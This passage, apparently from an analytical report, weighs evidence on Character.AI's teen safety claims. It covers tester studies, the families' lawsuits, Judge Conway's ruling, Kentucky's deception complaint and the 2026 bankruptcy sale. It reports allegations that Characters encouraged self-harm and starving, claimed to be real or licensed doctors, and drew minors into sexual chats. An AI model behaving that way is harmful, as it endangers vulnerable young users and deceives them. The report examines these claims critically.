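Most of the testers were adults looking for failures, and they sometimes raised the dangerous subjects themselves. That is a sensible way to find faults, but it does not show how often a teenager who asks for something harmless, such as help with a story, receives a sexual reply. ParentsTogether's figure of one harmful reply every four and a half minutes applies only to its own 50 hours of testing. To estimate a rate for real users, researchers would need a random sample of teenagers' chats, which only the company could provide.

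The choice of Characters can also affect the results. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, avoided Characters with openly toxic traits because these could inflate the rate of harm. They used one neutral boyfriend and one neutral girlfriend and collected 1,586 pairs of messages. Of the replies, 46.9 percent were emotionally neutral and 15.1 percent were caring. ParentsTogether's researchers spent most of their time with the liveliest Characters. Teenagers may well prefer lively Characters too, so neither selection is clearly fairer.

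60 Minutes read more than 300 pages of the 13-year-old's chats with one Character, in which she said 55 times that she felt suicidal. No tester had steered these chats, so they avoid the problem of staged prompts. But families usually share such records after something has gone wrong, so they aren't evidence of how common these conversations are. Hers also took place before the company introduced any of the safeguards discussed here.

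The companies' rules also discourage outside testing. Common Sense Media (2025) told the US Senate that its assessments technically violate the terms of service of nearly every major platform it evaluates, which creates legal uncertainty for researchers. Character.AI could reduce that uncertainty by giving testers permission and teen accounts.

With such access, they could compare teen and adult accounts, which is necessary to test the claim in the Community Guidelines. Common Sense got harmful replies on both kinds of account but did not publish matched counts.

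## What lawsuits and governments have alleged and established

Lawyers can sometimes obtain internal company records that testers can't. But the parts of a legal record differ greatly in how much they prove. A complaint is one side's account, not yet tested in court. Emails and account totals from the company's own files are stronger evidence, although lawyers choose which ones to quote. A ruling settles only the question before the judge, and a settlement ends a case without deciding who was right. By late October 2026, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a case-by-case guide (Moen, 2026).

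### The families' lawsuits

Megan Garcia of Florida brought the first case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died. The Kentucky Attorney General's later *Complaint* (2026) against the company describes her suit and cites four others.

| Suit | Filed | What the family alleges | Safety claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia, Florida | 22 October 2024 | A boy died after an intense sexual and emotional attachment to Characters | Users know that Characters are not real |
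| Two families, Texas | 9 December 2024 | Children harmed themselves after using the app | The service limits harmful content |
| Montoya and Peralta, Colorado | 15 September 2025 | A 13-year-old girl died after telling a Character about her suicidal thoughts | The service directs users in crisis to help |
| Two other families, Colorado and New York | 15 and 16 September 2025 | Characters drew children into sexual conversations | Filters block sexual content |

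Most of these cases aren't evidence that the later safeguards failed. The company announced its first set of changes on the day Garcia sued, months before it had a teen model or parental reports. The Texas families sued three days before the company announced the teen model, and the girl in Colorado died in November 2023. Kentucky gives no dates for the conversations in the last two cases, so some may have taken place on the teen model.

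The early cases are better evidence of what parents knew at the time. Garcia's complaint, as Kentucky summarises it, describes parents who limited their son's internet access and warned him about strangers and bullying online, but had never heard of generative AI. Even careful parents could hardly have asked about a risk they did not know existed, which is why Kentucky emphasises what the company told the public.

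### What the judge decided in May 2025

Character.AI, its founders and Google asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would allow the claim. Judge Anne Conway's order of 21 May 2025 therefore contains no finding that a Character caused the boy's death.

The judge let the claims of wrongful death, negligence and product liability go ahead, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). She dismissed the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet. She also dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the conduct Garcia alleged was not outrageous enough to meet the legal test.

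Product liability law holds companies liable for defective goods, and lawyers dispute whether it covers software that produces words. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Under that test, a missing age check would probably count as a defect. A single cruel reply is harder to classify because it is an expression, but the lack of a filter to stop it could be a defect.

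The company also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the case. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbots' output as speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report hosted by Middle Tennessee State University's Free Speech Center. In a passage quoted by Futurism, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why words that a language model strings together are speech. But she found that the company could invoke its users' right to receive that "speech".

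The law firm Akin Gump headlined its summary *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), which makes the order sound more final than it was. Conway declined to accept the First Amendment defence at that early stage of the case, but left room for the company to raise it again. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE called her analysis "cursory" and objected that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. A novelist, for example, is not usually liable when a reader imitates a character. Garcia's side could answer that a chatbot, unlike a novel, replies to a particular child for months and adjusts its story to what the child has just confessed.

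No higher court resolved the disagreement. Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026, according to the Reuters article *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026). The article mentions no admission of liability, and a settlement doesn't require one. Moen dates the dismissal of the settled Character.AI cases to October 2026. Other judges may consider Conway's order but do not have to follow it.

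### Kentucky's deception claim

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, on 8 January 2026. He argues that the product is dangerous and that the company misled people about the danger, so his case challenges the company's safety statements more directly than the families' suits do. His first claim relies on a consumer protection law that bans false, misleading or deceptive practices in trade. Four more concern children's data, privacy and the company's profits.

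Coleman quotes the Safety Center from an Internet Archive copy dated 24 February 2024, when the page was on the company's support site. The copy predates ConductAtlas' first capture by more than two years, so it supplies some of the wording missing from ConductAtlas' archive. The company wrote that it took "safety seriously" and would design its policies to put users' wellbeing first, and that its product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others".

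The complaint also lists content that, in Coleman's words, the company promised not to allow, such as pornography and the glorification of self-harm. It quotes executives Shazeer, who predicted in January 2023 that the service would be very helpful to people who were lonely or depressed, and Anand, who said in October 2025 that the company needed to "keep building the safest AI platform on the planet for entertainment purposes".

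To prove deception under Coleman's theory, Kentucky must show that the company's statements or omissions were likely to mislead reasonable consumers and were material, meaning that they could affect a decision such as whether to let a child use the app. To obtain penalties of $2,000 per violation, the state must also prove that the company acted wilfully.

Some of the quotations fit this theory poorly. A company's claim to take safety seriously is hard to disprove, and Anand was talking about what the company needed to do. The list of banned content may just be rules for users, which don't guarantee that users will follow them. The sentence about harmful responses is more useful to Kentucky, because a parent could reasonably read "should never" as a description of how the product behaves. The company could reply that "should" states a goal.

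Kentucky's case about omissions looks stronger. Coleman alleges that the company never told consumers eight things, including that Characters would insist they were real and encourage self-harm, and that the service had no effective age check. If the company knew these things and told parents only that it took safety seriously, it left out what they most needed to know.

Much therefore depends on what the company knew and when. Coleman points to the founders' years at Google, which had declined to release similar chatbots to the public. In a 2023 interview, Shazeer said that large companies worried about launching products that can say anything, and that he had wanted to launch "as fast as we can". These remarks are good evidence that he was in a hurry and knew in general terms that there were risks. They don't establish that he knew Characters were encouraging teenagers to hurt themselves.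 Internal reports and complaints would be better evidence of that.

The company may also rely on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Coleman argues in advance that the law does not apply, because the company's own model writes the replies. That argument seems right for the replies but is less clear for the name and description that a user gives a Character. Section 230 matters less to a claim about the company's own safety statements, because users did not write them.

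Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* presents the case as a possible model for other states. As of mid-October 2026, Kentucky was still the only state whose attorney general had sued Character.AI.

### The challenge to each safeguard

Coleman also reviews the measures the company introduced from October 2024. He says the first set was neither industry standard nor sufficient. He notes that in December 2024 the company put stronger disclaimers on Characters presented as therapists or doctors instead of banning them. He cites press reports that a teenager could avoid Parental Insights by changing the email address on the account or opening a new account.

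He also alleges that Stories shows users under 18 explicit relationships and violence, but he gives no example and cites no test.

The most serious allegation about the present service is that children could still reach open-ended chat after November 2025 by entering a false birth date. Coleman states this as fact in one paragraph but elsewhere alleges it "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they think something is true but lack direct proof. The specific test he cites, by 60 Minutes, used adults, so it can't show how often the age-detection model identifies real teenagers.

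### What the redactions hid

The January version of Kentucky's complaint has long redacted passages covering user numbers, details about age checks, examples of chats, and complaints users sent to the company. Kentucky obtained some of this material from Character.AI during its investigation, and a state law and a confidentiality agreement limited what it could publish. The state asked the court to keep the full version sealed at first but reserved the right to challenge the redactions.

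On 7 October 2026 Coleman filed the complaint without the redactions. According to Horwitz, the newly visible passages describe Characters that allegedly encouraged users in 2025 to harm themselves or stop eating. They also include a March 2025 email in which a user complained to the company's help centre about an abusive reply. The help centre had sent an automated message promising to look into it.

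These examples matter because they date from after the teen model's launch. A complaint in the company's inbox also shows that the company received a warning, even if no one read it. But Horwitz found that the circumstances of the chats were unclear and that the filing did not include every user's age, though Kentucky alleges that at least some of the users were children. It is therefore unclear whether any of the chats used the teen model.

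In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour and could not. The company had added safeguards since 2025, and one reporter could easily miss a rare failure, so the result is weak evidence about whether the earlier chats happened.

The best available count of declared minors also comes from the company's records. Other attorneys general, citing Kentucky's complaint, say that more than 21.6 million American accounts had been created by 13 March 2025, more than 2.1 million of them with a stated age under 18. That is just under 10 percent, which fits the share Anand gave in public.

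Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters about the unredacted complaint, though it has said that it prioritises users' safety. Earlier in 2026 it had outlined further measures, including stronger monitoring of conversations and better access to mental health resources (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Those measures may help users now, but they do not address the allegation that the company's earlier statements were misleading.

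Moen's guide lists no ruling on Kentucky's deception claim. The company filed for bankruptcy five days after Coleman unsealed his allegations. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but American law lets governments continue many consumer protection cases. They generally can't collect penalties outside the bankruptcy process. Kentucky also wants an order that would bar deceptive conduct and bind the company's successors, with fines of up to $25,000 for each breach. Such an order could remain in force under a new owner, who might drop a voluntary safety policy.

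### Other government action

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered Character Technologies and six other companies to explain how they assess and limit their chatbots' effects on children. The agency can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the order is not an allegation against Character.AI.

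States have been more direct about Characters that pose as clinicians. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general accused Character.AI and Meta of misleading children with claims about mental health. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board brought an action over a Character that allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), an article on a small news site. The company has relied on disclaimers for such Characters. The board objects to the claim of a licence itself, so it probably doesn't need to prove that anyone followed bad advice.

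### The bankruptcy and the sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, citing high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits. Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale must address unresolved safety and privacy problems. They wrote that their investigations had found possible violations of state law and that talks with the company had not produced an agreement before it filed.

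According to Bot Mutiny, the attorneys general listed nine conditions for a buyer. Five concern safety:

- an age check that does not rely only on a typed birth date
- limits on minors' open-ended chat
- removal of Characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers
- safeguards for users in crisis
- an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether Characters are human

The other four concern data, including a chance for every user to delete theirs before a sale.

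Several of the nine conditions resemble things the company said it was already doing, but a court could enforce the conditions. The attorneys general pointed out that the company had restricted teen chat voluntarily and that a buyer could bring it back. Yet the draft sale contract contained none of the conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

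In November a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, agreed to buy the service for $10 million. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that existing privacy promises to users would have ended when the sale closed. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the auction included data from those accounts and that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. By then 41 states and the District of Columbia had objected.

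The objectors said Character.AI had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). But Bot Mutiny found no promise in the privacy policy against transferring it. Both could be right, because a company can promise not to sell data to advertisers while keeping the right to transfer it to whoever buys the business.

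On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a higher bid, worth more than $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adult users' accounts and chat histories would move to the buyer with the service, but under-18 accounts and associated data would not. In the announcement, the company did not say whether it would delete the teenagers' data or whether teenagers could open new accounts under the new owner.

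The exclusion is a real concession, and the states' pressure probably helped bring it about. But the company can exclude only accounts it recognises as minors'. If a girl joined at thirteen in 2023 using an adult's birth date and the age-detection model never identified her as a minor, her conversations would go to the buyer. The attorneys general had warned in October that the company had probably misclassified a significant amount of minors' data as adults'.

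The company also said the buyer was committed to maintaining its "high safety and privacy standards", but it did not list the safeguards the buyer would have to keep. State regulators were still resisting the deal on 3 December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court must approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete the sale around 31 December.
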